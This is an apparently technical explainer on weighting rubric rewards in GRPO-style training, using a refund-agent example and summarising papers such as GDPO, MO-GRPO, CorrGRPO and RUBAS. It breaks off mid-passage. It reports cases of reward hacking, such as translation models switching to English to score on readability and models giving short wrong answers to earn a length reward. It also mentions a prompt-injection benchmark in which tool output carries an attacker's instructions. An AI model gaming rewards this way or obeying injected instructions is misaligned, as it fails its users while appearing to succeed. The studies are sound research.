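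$$\mathbf{A}\mathbf{w}=\lambda_{\max}\mathbf{w},\qquad \sum_k w_k=1,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. For $K$ criteria, $\lambda_{\max}$ equals $K$ if the comparisons fit together perfectly and exceeds it otherwise. If the excess is too large, as when the model prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, it repeats the comparisons with its earlier reasons in view.

Suppose the model ranks the refund agent's dimensions in the order outcome, procedure, message, economy. With $\alpha=2$ the weights are 0.39, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.14. Message and economy together still outweigh procedure, so without a gate C still beats A. With $\alpha=3$ the weights are 0.48, 0.27, 0.16 and 0.09, and A beats C. The comparisons supply only the order of importance. The ratios between the weights depend on $\alpha$, which the designer has to choose, again by testing on pairs of whole trajectories.

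Yang and colleagues tested several weighting methods on six collections of paired answers, in which people or reference labels had marked the better one. All methods used the same criteria and the same pass-or-fail verdicts. Their own method was the most accurate on all six, with relative gains of 1.6 to 5.8 per cent over equal weights. Categories like those of Gunjal and colleagues also beat equal weights on all six, by up to 3.6 per cent. Asking a model directly for numerical weights did worse than equal weights on two of the six. Models seem to be better at sorting and comparing criteria than at giving them numerical weights. The gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked $\alpha$ separately for each collection, although any value of 2 or more gave similar accuracy.

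They also trained three small models with GRPO on ordinary chat requests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the smallest model's length-corrected win rate was 16.7 per cent before training, 19.1 after training with equal weights and 23.5 after training with the new weights. For the most capable of the three, the figures were 42.1, 43.7 and 46.4. The weights made a difference here, unlike the labels in the medical experiments, but the two sets of experiments used different tasks, rubrics and judges, and nobody has run both comparisons on the same data.

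The number of questions grows with the square of the number of criteria, so four dimensions need 12 questions and ten criteria need 90. That is little work if one rubric serves every refund, but more if each task has its own. Yang and colleagues also warn that in specialised fields such as healthcare, the comparing model may lack the knowledge to rank one criterion above another, and they suggest that experts make those comparisons. For the refund agent, the shop's own staff could answer all 12 questions in a few minutes.

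## How the training algorithm changes the weights

The weights determine which of two attempts gets the higher reward, but each dimension's influence on the policy also depends on how much its scores vary within a group of attempts. A dimension with a large weight can therefore influence training less than one with a small weight if its scores vary little.

### Weight times spread

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. Since the reward is a weighted sum, one can do the subtraction separately for each dimension. If attempt $i$ scores $s_{d,i}$ on dimension $d$, and $\bar s_d$ is the group's mean score on that dimension, the advantage is

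$$A_i=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_d w_d\,(s_{d,i}-\bar s_d).$$

Every term has the same divisor, so the relative influence of two dimensions within a group depends only on their weights and on the typical size of their deviations. That typical size is the standard deviation $\sigma_d$ of the scores on the dimension. The product $w_d\sigma_d$ is the dimension's effective weight, or its pull on the update. (The formula assumes that every attempt in the group passes the gates.)

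For a pass-or-fail criterion that a fraction $p$ of attempts pass, the spread is

$$\sigma_d=\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The standard deviation of a pass/fail score is highest, at 0.5, when half of the attempts pass, and it is zero when all or none pass. Suppose that at the start of training the refund agent gives the right refund in 5 per cent of attempts and writes a good message in half of them. The outcome has a weight of 0.5, so its pull is 0.5 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.109. The message has a weight of 0.2, so its pull is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The two have nearly the same pull, even though the designer gave the outcome two and a half times the weight of the message. Restoring the intended ratio would take an outcome weight of about 1.15, which would be far too high once the agent got half of its refunds right.

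A criterion has no pull when every attempt passes it or every attempt fails it. For example, once the agent always verifies the customer's identity, that criterion stops affecting the update until some attempts skip the check again. The pulls therefore change during training even if the rubric weights stay fixed, though some methods adjust those too. If the agent improves to 50 per cent correct refunds and 95 per cent good messages, the pulls become 0.25 and 0.044.

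The four refund attempts, scored without gates, have these values:

| Dimension | Weight | Spread of scores | Pull | Correlation with advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | +0.98 |
| Procedure | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.043 | −0.63 |
| Message | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.050 | +0.17 |
| Economy | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.022 | −0.50 |

The outcome has half of the weight and more than two thirds of the total pull. The last column follows from a theorem that Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved for summed rewards. With the weights written out, it is

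$$\operatorname{Corr}(s_d,A)=\frac{w_d\sigma_d^2+\sum_{k\neq d}w_k\operatorname{Cov}(s_d,s_k)}{\sigma\,\sigma_d}.$$

If the dimensions are uncorrelated, their covariances are zero and the correlation is the pull divided by $\sigma$. Otherwise, the correlation also depends on the covariances. In this group, only trajectory C has a low procedure score, and C has the highest total. The advantage therefore tends to be higher where procedure is worse, even though procedure has a positive weight. A larger group would probably also contain careful attempts with good outcomes, which would weaken this effect.

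### What the shared divisor does

The divisor $\sigma$ is the same for all dimensions in a group but differs between groups, so the message counts most in groups where the agent got every refund wrong. Consider groups of 16 attempts in which half of the messages are good, and ignore procedure and economy. If 5 per cent of refunds are correct, about 44 per cent of groups contain none. The rewards in such a group are 0.2 or 0, depending only on the message, and their standard deviation is 0.1. A good message therefore gets an advantage of +1 and a poor one −1. In a group with one correct refund, where that attempt's message is of average quality for the group, a good message adds only 0.57 to the advantage.

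The size of the message weight has no effect on the advantages in groups without a correct refund. A weight of 0.02 would make both the rewards and their standard deviation ten times smaller, so the advantages would still be +1 and −1.

The division also removes information about how much better one attempt is than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company Nvidia, consider two attempts scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If one attempt passes neither and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, so passing both criteria brings no more reinforcement than passing one. (Liu and colleagues divide by one less than the group size when they compute the standard deviation. The convention used for the refund group gives −1 and +1, again in both cases.)

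Summing also discards which criteria an attempt passed, so two attempts with the same total get the same advantage. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove this for continuous scores in *BalCapRL* and regard it as a defect in their task, training models to describe images. It is less clearly a defect in a rubric with deliberate weights, because the designer chose how much each criterion counts relative to the others and so asked for these attempts to count as equal. The objection is stronger if someone has added scores from different tools without thinking about their scales.

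### Normalising each score separately

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, changes the order of the operations:

1. For each dimension, subtract the group's mean score and divide by that dimension's own standard deviation.
2. Multiply the result by the dimension's weight.
3. Add the weighted results for each attempt.
4. Normalise these sums over the whole training batch, which contains many groups.

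In symbols,

$$A'_i=\sum_d w_d\,\frac{s_{d,i}-\bar s_d}{\sigma_d},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{A'_i-\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first step gives every dimension that varies a spread of 1, so its pull within a group equals its written weight. In the example with two attempts, passing one criterion gives advantages of ±0.71 before the batch step and passing both gives ±1.41. The batch step stops the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. It divides every group by the same number, so the difference between the two cases survives. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' training runs failed to converge.

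They also claim that GDPO can distinguish attempts with equal totals. This holds for some groups with more than two criteria, but not for their example, in which two of three attempts pass only the first criterion and the third passes only the second. With equal weights, each attempt's two normalised scores are exact opposites and add up to zero. Suppose instead that there are three criteria, and that two of four attempts pass only the first, one passes only the second and one passes only the third. The first two attempts then get −0.15 and the other two +0.15, because GDPO favours attempts that pass a rarer criterion.

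MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues had published four months earlier, also normalises each reward separately, but it adds the results with equal weights and has no batch step. If the $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage, whatever its original spread. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change the advantage. This is convenient when rewards have arbitrary scales, but it also means that rubric weights have no effect if they are applied before normalisation. For example, if the code multiplies the outcome score by 0.5 first, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.5, so the code has to apply the weights after normalising.

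GDPO never computes the total that a gate is supposed to cancel, so if an attempt fails a gate, the code must set all its scores to zero before the first step. For the four refund attempts, this gives A 0.95, B 0.20, C −1.07 and D −0.08 before the batch step, the same order as GRPO with gates. Without gates, C still comes first under GDPO, with 0.41 against A's 0.24, so normalising the scores separately does not replace the gate on the identity check.

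### Experiments with the two orders

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models on mathematics without reference answers, using two rewards with a weight of 0.5 each. One reward was the share of attempts in the group that reached the same final answer, and the other was the model's certainty about its own words. The researchers measured the size of the gradient that each reward produced on the log-probabilities of the tokens. When they summed the rewards before normalising them, the gradient from the certainty reward was 10 to 20 times larger than the gradient from the agreement reward throughout training. When they normalised each reward separately, the two gradients were similar in size.

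The order also affected accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 67.2 per cent after 280 training steps with separate normalisation and 46.5 per cent with summing first. Each figure comes from a single run. Both runs included a penalty on the 2 per cent of tokens most likely to make the model's output too uniform. Without that penalty, accuracy with separate normalisation fell from 56.6 per cent to 1.1 per cent between steps 240 and 260.

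Ichihara and colleagues trained translation models on one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With GRPO, a small Llama model stopped translating into Japanese and answered in English. One of its English answers scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. A judge preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's in 35.6 per cent of cases after GRPO and 68.8 per cent after MO-GRPO. When translating into Chinese, the same base model wrote in another language 68.7 per cent of the time after GRPO and 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO.

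Much of that failure came from a gap in the readability reward. When the researchers added a large penalty for text that was not Chinese, the GRPO model's share of such text fell to 1.2 per cent, and the judge preferred its translations 71.5 per cent of the time, up from 33.2 per cent. The same penalty raised MO-GRPO's figure from 71.7 to 74.0 per cent. Balancing the rewards' influence and fixing the readability reward therefore worked about equally well on their own.

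Liu and colleagues tested tool calling with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples, with four attempts per question, and averaged the results of five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of whether models call the right functions with the right arguments:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
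|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without division by $\sigma$ | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Removing the division distinguishes totals of (0, 1) from (0, 2), but the model trained this way never learned the format. A likely reason is that format scores have a spread of at most 0.5, compared with 3 for correctness, and without the division nothing enlarges format differences in groups where correctness hardly varies. GDPO's gains are modest but appear on both measures. They are weak evidence about long tasks, because none of these models exceeded 5 per cent accuracy on the multi-turn part of the test.

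### An easy reward next to a hard one

Some rewards remain easier to earn than others even when each is normalised separately. Liu and colleagues trained three models with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Training ran for 500 steps on 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem. With both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, earned nearly full marks for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model solved 29.8 per cent before training, 29.4 per cent after GDPO and 23.1 per cent after GRPO. All three models scored higher on AIME with GDPO than with GRPO, by 2.3 to 6.3 percentage points, but the two larger models were slightly more accurate with GRPO on some of the other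 tests.

The researchers then tried to give correctness more influence on the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. They first lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to as little as 0.25, keeping the correctness weight at 1. They also tried giving the length reward only if the answer was correct. On AIME, the percentages of correct answers and of answers over the length limit were as follows.

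| Length reward | Weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: too long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4 | 85.6 | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| For any short answer | 1 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| For any short answer | 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| For any short answer | 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |
| Only if correct | 1 | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| Only if correct | 0.5 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
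| Only if correct | 0.25 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 32.8 |

With the original reward, halving the length weight barely changed how often the model broke the limit, and a quarter of the weight still kept nearly all answers short. Accuracy rose somewhat but stayed below its level before training. The earlier calculation partly explains this for GRPO. When the model gets a problem wrong in every attempt, only length varies, so the length weight cancels and short wrong answers get the full positive advantage.

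The conditional reward removes that incentive. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length, a long correct answer gets 1, and a short correct answer gets 1 plus the length weight. A group without a correct answer produces no update from these rewards. With this reward, GDPO raised accuracy above its starting point and cut the share of overlong answers from 85.6 to 12.3 per cent. Lowering the length weight again had the expected effect of allowing more long answers. However, the conditional reward controls length less well on hard problems, where the model has fewer correct answers from which to learn brevity.

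The equivalent for the refund agent is to award the economy score only if the refund is correct. The reward for trajectory D, the immediate hand-off, would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, and the reward for B, which paid the wrong amount, would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. The outcome and economy scores would also rise together more often. According to Ichihara and colleagues' formula, this added covariance strengthens the correlation between the outcome score and the advantage.

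Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, where they rewarded passing tests, short answers that pass every test, and code that runs without errors. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, both methods passed 65.6 per cent of tests, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers (15.8 against 19.3 per cent) and fewer programs with errors (2.5 against 3.9 per cent).

### Changing only the size of each group's update

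Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the weighted sum and change the divisor:

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_d w_d\,(s_{d,i}-\bar s_d)}{\sqrt{\sum_d\sum_k\rho_{dk}}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\rho_{dk}$ is the correlation between the scores on dimensions $d$ and $k$ within the group. A dimension's correlation with itself counts as 1 if its scores vary and 0 if they don't. The divisor is therefore about 1 if a single dimension varies, $\sqrt K$ if $K$ uncorrelated dimensions vary, and $K$ if $K$ perfectly correlated dimensions vary.

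CorrGRPO has the same numerator as GRPO, so it keeps the relative influence of the dimensions within each group. Hu and colleagues show that the gradient from one group's rewards keeps its direction and changes only in size, which changes how much each group counts in the batch. The table compares the three methods in groups of 16 refund attempts, eight of which have good messages. In the group with one correct refund, that attempt also has a good message. In the group with eight correct refunds, correctness and message quality are uncorrelated. Each entry is how much a good message or a correct refund adds to an attempt's advantage, before GDPO's batch step.

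| Correct refunds in group | Source of advantage | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Good message | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | Good message | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Correct refund | 2.67 | 1.94 | 0.30 |
| 8 | Good message | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 8 | Correct refund | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Values can be compared only within a column, because the methods use different overall scales. A good message in a group without correct refunds counts for more than a correct refund in a group with eight correct refunds under GRPO, but for less under GDPO and CorrGRPO. However, CorrGRPO does not recover the distinction from Liu and colleagues' example. It divides by 1 when the totals are 0 and 1, and by 2 when they are 0 and 2, so the advantages are −0.5 and +0.5 in both cases.

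Hu and colleagues compared all three methods on Python programming with seven weighted rewards, using four Qwen2.5-Coder models. Averaged over four tests, the share of problems solved was:

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO ranked first at every model size. The table also includes an independent team's test of GDPO, which clearly beat GRPO only on the largest model.

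Their security experiment is closer to the refund agent's work. An agent makes several tool calls for a user while a tool's output contains an attacker's instructions. It gets one reward for completing the user's task and another if the attack fails, so it can earn the second without doing anything useful. On Agent Security Bench, which the researchers did not use for training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.0 per cent on a combined measure of usefulness and security before training, 31.4 after GRPO and 47.9 after CorrGRPO. For Qwen3-8B, the two methods differed by only 1.3 points. This experiment did not include GDPO.

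### What separate normalisation costs

Dividing each dimension by its own spread makes rare differences count more. In the group with one correct refund, the correct refund adds 4.7 times as much as a good message under GRPO and 9.7 times as much under GDPO. This helps when the rare difference is success at the main task, but trivial differences are amplified too. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts score 1 for economy and one scores 0.9 because of a repeated lookup. In the weighted sum, the lookup lowers that attempt's reward to about 0.009 below the group mean. After separate normalisation, its economy score is 3.87 standard deviations below the mean, which lowers the advantage by 0.39 even with a weight of only 0.1. The result would be the same if the attempt had scored 0 or 0.99 for economy, because the normalisation discards the size of the difference. By comparison, a correct refund in a group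 with eight correct refunds adds only 0.5.

Judge errors cause the same problem. If all the messages are equally good and a judge's scores differ only by random amounts of 0.02, normalisation stretches that noise to the same spread as a real difference in quality. Ichihara and colleagues warn against equal weights when reward models differ in reliability or when goals, such as safety and style, have different priorities. Lowering a dimension's weight after normalisation can limit the damage, but it also reduces the dimension's influence in groups where the judge has found a real difference.

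Giving rewards equal influence can also stop progress if two of them conflict. Ichihara and colleagues trained models on a quality score that favours long answers together with a reward for matching a reference length. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged. The researchers consider this the right result because both rewards matter, but a designer who would accept a slightly worse length match for better quality would have to give the quality score more weight.

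A fixed scale avoids most of these problems. In one test, Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used those values throughout training. This prevented the collapse into easy text almost as well as MO-GRPO, which suggests that comparable scales matter more than normalising afresh in every group. With a fixed scale, a repeated lookup would remain a small difference. But the estimates can go out of date as the policy or the tasks change, and the researchers report unstable learning when the data's statistics differed from the estimates. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* adjusts scales another way, by remapping each criterion's scores before summing them.

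### Choosing a method

Whether to sum the scores before normalising them or normalise each one separately depends on what the weights are for. If all scores run from 0 to 1 in units that the designer understands, and the weights express acceptable trade-offs between them, the sum should come first, because separate normalisation would change those trade-offs in every group. If the scores come from sources with unrelated scales, such as a reward model and a length formula, they need a common scale before anyone can interpret the weights. A fixed scale is the safer first choice, and GDPO is the alternative if the spreads of the scores change too much during training. Dimensions with noisy judges or almost constant scores should keep a fixed scale in either case.

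The refund agent belongs in the first group. Its designer should sum the scores and log each dimension's weight times its spread, along with the share of groups in which only minor dimensions vary. If that share is high, CorrGRPO's divisor is worth testing, though the evidence comes from one team and models of at most 8 billion parameters. If an easy dimension improves while the outcome does not, making that dimension's score conditional on the outcome is more reliable than lowering its weight.

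## What trained agents do when the weights change

Calculations on a single group show which attempts an update favours, but finding out how a model's behaviour changes requires retraining it with different weights. Few researchers have done this with agents. Some weight changes moved a safety score by up to 12 points, while others had effects too small to distinguish from chance.

### Removing one dimension at a time

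The most detailed experiments are in *RUBAS*. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote its 2,353 training tasks and a rubric for each. In 2,000 of the tasks a careless agent would do harm, 235 are legitimate but sensitive, and 118 are ordinary requests. The rubrics have four dimensions:

- tool use: which tools the agent calls, and in what order;
- arguments: the values it passes to them, such as an amount within a permitted range;
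- response: the safety of the final message, including whether the agent refuses when it should;
- helpfulness: whether it completes legitimate requests.

Code checks every criterion except refusal, which a separate model detects. The weights depend on the type of task:

| Type of task | Tool use | Arguments | Response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
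| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Apart from penalties for unfinished attempts and missing reasoning, the reward is the weighted average of the dimension scores. If a rubric uses every dimension with a positive weight, tool use makes up half of the reward on a harmful task and a ninth on an ordinary one. Training used GRPO with eight attempts per task and at most four turns per attempt, so the tasks are short for an agent.

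The researchers then trained the model four more times, each with one dimension's weight set to zero. The model was Qwen3-8B, judging by its scores with the full reward. The safety score is 100 minus the average rate of unsafe behaviour on four benchmarks. Utility is accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

| Reward | Safety | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.3 | 83.7 |
| All four dimensions | 84.1 | 79.5 |
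| Without tool use | 78.4 | almost unchanged |
| Without arguments | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Without response | 72.1 | almost unchanged |
| Without helpfulness | slightly higher | 77.4 |

The response and tool-use dimensions made the agent safer without visibly reducing its utility. The other two involve a trade-off. Without the arguments dimension, the agent gained 6.2 points of safety and lost 3.8 points of utility. An agent that acts less will usually do less harm but also finish less work, so the higher safety score alone is not a reason to drop the dimension. The shop would face the same choice with a refund agent so careful that it rarely issued refunds.

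Removing helpfulness from the reward had a small effect, but its weight was already zero on harmful tasks, which make up 85 per cent of the training set. The experiment therefore changed the reward on at most 353 tasks.

Removing arguments from the reward changed safety more than removing tool use did, even though arguments have a weight of only 0.5 out of 6 on harmful tasks. The effect may come from the sensitive tasks, where arguments have nearly a quarter of the weight. It may also come from groups in which only the argument scores differed, since even a small weight then determines the advantages. The effect may also be partly chance, because the comparison gives one score per setting without a margin of error.

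### Why moderate changes often do little

*RUBAS* compared its fixed weights with weights that the rubric-writing model chose for each task. Across three models, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher and utility scores between 1.0 points lower and 0.8 points higher. The researchers used this study to select the fixed weights, so the comparison may slightly overstate their advantage. Replacing the whole rubric with a simple rule about refusals and tool calls lowered safety by 8.3 points on Qwen3-8B, but by only 1.6 on the larger Qwen3-14B.

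A calculation shows why two reasonable sets of weights can train similar agents. Suppose the dimension scores vary equally within a group and are uncorrelated. The correlation between the rewards under weights $w$ and the rewards under weights $v$ is then

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_w,R_v)=\frac{\sum_d w_d v_d}{\sqrt{\sum_d w_d^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_d v_d^2}}.$$

GRPO shifts and rescales rewards to get advantages, so the advantages under two sets of weights have the same correlation as the rewards. Replacing the weights for harmful tasks (3.0, 0.5 and 2.5) with three equal weights gives a correlation of 0.88 with the original, so the update would still favour mostly the same attempts. Removing the response dimension gives 0.77, and removing tool use gives 0.65.

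The correlation measures how much the update changes, but not what the agent learns from the change. By this calculation, removing tool use should matter more than removing the response dimension, but in the experiment it mattered less. One possible reason is that attempts that misuse a tool usually also end in an unsafe message, so the response score still penalises most of them.

The weights matter even less when scores rise and fall together, because the correlation between the two rewards moves closer to 1. They matter more when scores conflict. In the earlier example of a thorough and a fast policy, the winner switched at equal weights. Near that point, the two kinds of attempt get almost the same reward, but dividing by the standard deviation scales the advantages back up to full size. If a group contains only these two kinds, a tiny change in the weights can therefore reverse the whole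 update.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, tested a reward whose parts mostly agree. Their model, which follows written instructions and is not an agent, first writes its own rubric for a request and then answers. One part of the reward scores the answer against a reference rubric, a second part scores it against the model's own rubric, and a third checks the format. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with several ratios between the first two parts and tested it on three sets of instructions:

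| Reference : own rubric | IFEval | IFBench | InfoBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 64.9 | 23.1 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| 5 : 3 | 65.1 | 23.1 | 83.1 | 57.1 |
| 1 : 1 | 64.7 | 23.1 | 83.6 | 57.1 |
| 3 : 5 | 65.6 | 24.8 | 83.2 | 57.9 |
| Own only | 64.7 | 25.9 | 81.0 | 57.2 |

Yu and colleagues say the three mixed ratios scored within 1.3 per cent of each other, although the IFBench scores differ by 1.7 points. Removing one of the two parts lowered the average by only about a point. This may be because both parts score the same answer, and two rubrics for the same request are likely to share many requirements. Changing the weights within the rubrics had just as little effect. Counting hard rules twice as much as general principles gave an average of 45.2 on IFEval and IFBench, compared with 44.6 for equal weights.

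The ratio did affect how useful the trained models' rubrics were for judging answers, which the three tests don't measure. The researchers gave these rubrics to a judge, which used them to pick the best of several answers. The judge's accuracy was 74.6 per cent with rubrics from the model trained only on the reference rubric, and 68.1 per cent with rubrics from the model trained only on its own rubric. Before reinforcement learning, it was 71.7 per cent. The ratio also affected the test scores of a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, which averaged 43.2 on IFEval and IFBench when trained on its own rubric alone and 39.6 when trained on the reference rubric alone.

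### A price on steps

A charge for each step conflicts directly with thoroughness, so its weight should matter more. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, used such a charge for an agent that repairs faults in real software projects. Their reward for an attempt of $|\tau|$ steps is

$$R(\tau)=\text{success}(\tau)-\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{|\tau|-L}{T-L}\right),$$

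where success is 1 if the repaired code passes the tests and 0 otherwise, $T$ is the maximum number of steps, and $L$ is a threshold below which steps are free.

Suppose the threshold is 20 steps and the maximum is 40. Each step past the threshold lowers the reward by 0.05, so a success after 30 steps earns 0.5, and a success on the last permitted step earns 0, the same as a quick failure. If an agent has used 20 steps and expects to need $k$ more, with a chance $p$ of success, it earns $p-k/20$ on average if it continues and 0 if it stops. Taking ten more steps is better than stopping only if the chance of success is above one half.

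Golubev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on its own successful attempts, then trained it in two further stages. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, it solved 20.5 per cent before the first stage, 35.7 after it and 39.0 after the second. In the second stage they doubled the maximum number of steps, and the agent's attempts became longer. Doubling the maximum reduces the penalty for each step unless the threshold rises by the same number of steps. But the second stage also allowed twice as much text and used harder problems, so the longer attempts can't be attributed to a smaller penalty.

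For the refund agent, the observed effect of penalizing extra lookups can depend on which weights are tried. In the earlier example of hidden partial refunds, always making the six extra lookups adds 0.05 to the average reward, while the penalty subtracts $0.6\,w_e$, where $w_e$ is the economy weight. The lookups therefore raise the net reward only when $w_e$ is below about 0.083.

| Economy weight | Change in average reward from always checking |
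|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.038 |
| 0.08 | +0.002 |
| 0.09 | −0.004 |
| 0.30 | −0.130 |

A designer who tried weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would see an agent that never checks and might conclude that the weight doesn't matter. Lowering the weight to 0.02 could reverse the behaviour. The result is also unpredictable near the break-even point, because random differences between attempts can easily hide a difference of 0.002 in average reward.

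The switch is less abrupt if the agent can tell suspicious cases from ordinary ones. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of a hidden refund is above $1.2\,w_e$, which is 6 per cent for an economy weight $w_e$ of 0.05 and 12 per cent for a weight of 0.1. As the weight rises, the agent first stops checking the cases least likely to contain a hidden refund.

A threshold like that of Golubev and colleagues avoids the problem for moderate amounts of work. If an ordinary refund takes eight steps and the penalty begins at the sixteenth, the six extra lookups are not penalized, but endless repetition still is. But the penalty works only if long attempts stay in the training data. Golubev and colleagues warn against the common practice of discarding attempts that exceed the model's context length. Many of their overlong attempts came from an agent stuck in a loop, and without these examples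 it could not learn to avoid looping.

### Raising the weight of what the agent fails

The weights so far stayed fixed during training. *CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes them in every group. Its agents carry out office tasks across several simulated services, such as a calendar and a mailbox, and a task counts as complete only if every criterion holds. After initial training on successful examples, the agent already met most of the easy criteria but often missed the last few. The method therefore gives more weight to criteria that fewer attempts pass:

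$$w_j=\lambda+(1-p_j),\qquad R_i=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,b_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here $p_j$ is the fraction of the group's attempts that pass criterion $j$, $b_{ij}$ is 1 if attempt $i$ passes it and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments. All attempts in a group share the same weights.

For groups of eight, the size used in training, the weights and the resulting pulls (weight times spread) are:

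| Attempts that pass | Weight | Pull with equal weights | Pull with the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.885 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.135 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

With equal weights, a criterion that only one attempt passes has as much influence on training as a criterion that seven attempts pass. The new weights give the first criterion more than six times the influence of the second. A criterion that every attempt fails gets the largest weight but still has no influence.

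On an evaluation set, the run with these weights started at about 0.63 and the run with equal weights at 0.68. The run with these weights moved ahead around step 50, and by step 140 it scored about 0.76, compared with 0.67 for equal weights. That lead calls for some caution because the runs already differed by 0.05 at the start, when the weights had had little time to act. Reinforcement learning overall added only 1.2 points on average across eight benchmarks. *CompoWorld* gives scores for four of them both after the initial training and at the end. SkillsBench rose from 40.9 to 47.7 and DeepPlanning hardly changed, while AutomationBench fell from 32.7 to 32.3 and a test of banking support fell from 17.9 to 16.5. The benchmark results don't include a reinforcement learning run with equal weights.

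The formula also doesn't account for how important each criterion is. Suppose seven of eight refund attempts verify the customer's identity and two of eight end with a friendly sign-off. The identity check gets a weight of 0.135 and the sign-off 0.76, so an attempt with the sign-off but no identity check outscores one with the identity check but no sign-off. Conditions that the shop will not trade away therefore have to stay outside the weighting, as gates. For the remaining criteria, one could multiply the designer's weight by the completion gap instead of replacing the weight with the gap.

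### Limits on how far the weights may move

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, keep the designer's priorities while letting the weights follow the model's errors. Their criteria for medical answers fall into four classes of severity: nice to have, should have, must have, and contraindication, which covers things that the answer must avoid. Each class has a base weight. Every training question also has a twin with one fact changed, such as the patient's age, and the method groups criteria by class and by how they differ between the twins. If $\omega_h$ is the base weight of class $h$, a criterion in group $g$ has the weight

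$$w_k=\omega_h\,e^{\tau_g},\qquad \tau_g\leftarrow\tau_g+\eta\,(L_g-\bar L).$$

$L_g$ is the group's failure rate, $\bar L$ is the mean failure rate over all groups, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights adjust. The weights change only at the end of each training stage.

For example, suppose the base weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8. If a group of must-have criteria fails 60 per cent of the time, the mean is 40 per cent and $\eta$ is 0.5, then $\tau_g$ rises by 0.1 and the weight goes from 4 to 4.42. The method caps $\tau_g$ at the smallest gap between neighbouring classes, here a factor of two in either direction. The cap alone would let a nice-to-have weight double to 2 while a should-have weight halved to 1, so a separate rule keeps the classes in order of severity.

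Fan and Yoon also revise the wording of criteria during training. With a 4-billion-parameter model, freezing both the wording and the weights lowered the score by 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and by 4.4 points on MMOral-OPG, a set of questions about dental X-rays. Revising the wording contributed more than adapting the weights on HealthBench-Hard, but less on MMOral-OPG.

They then trained a new model from the start with the rubric that the full method had arrived at. The table sets this beside their other results:

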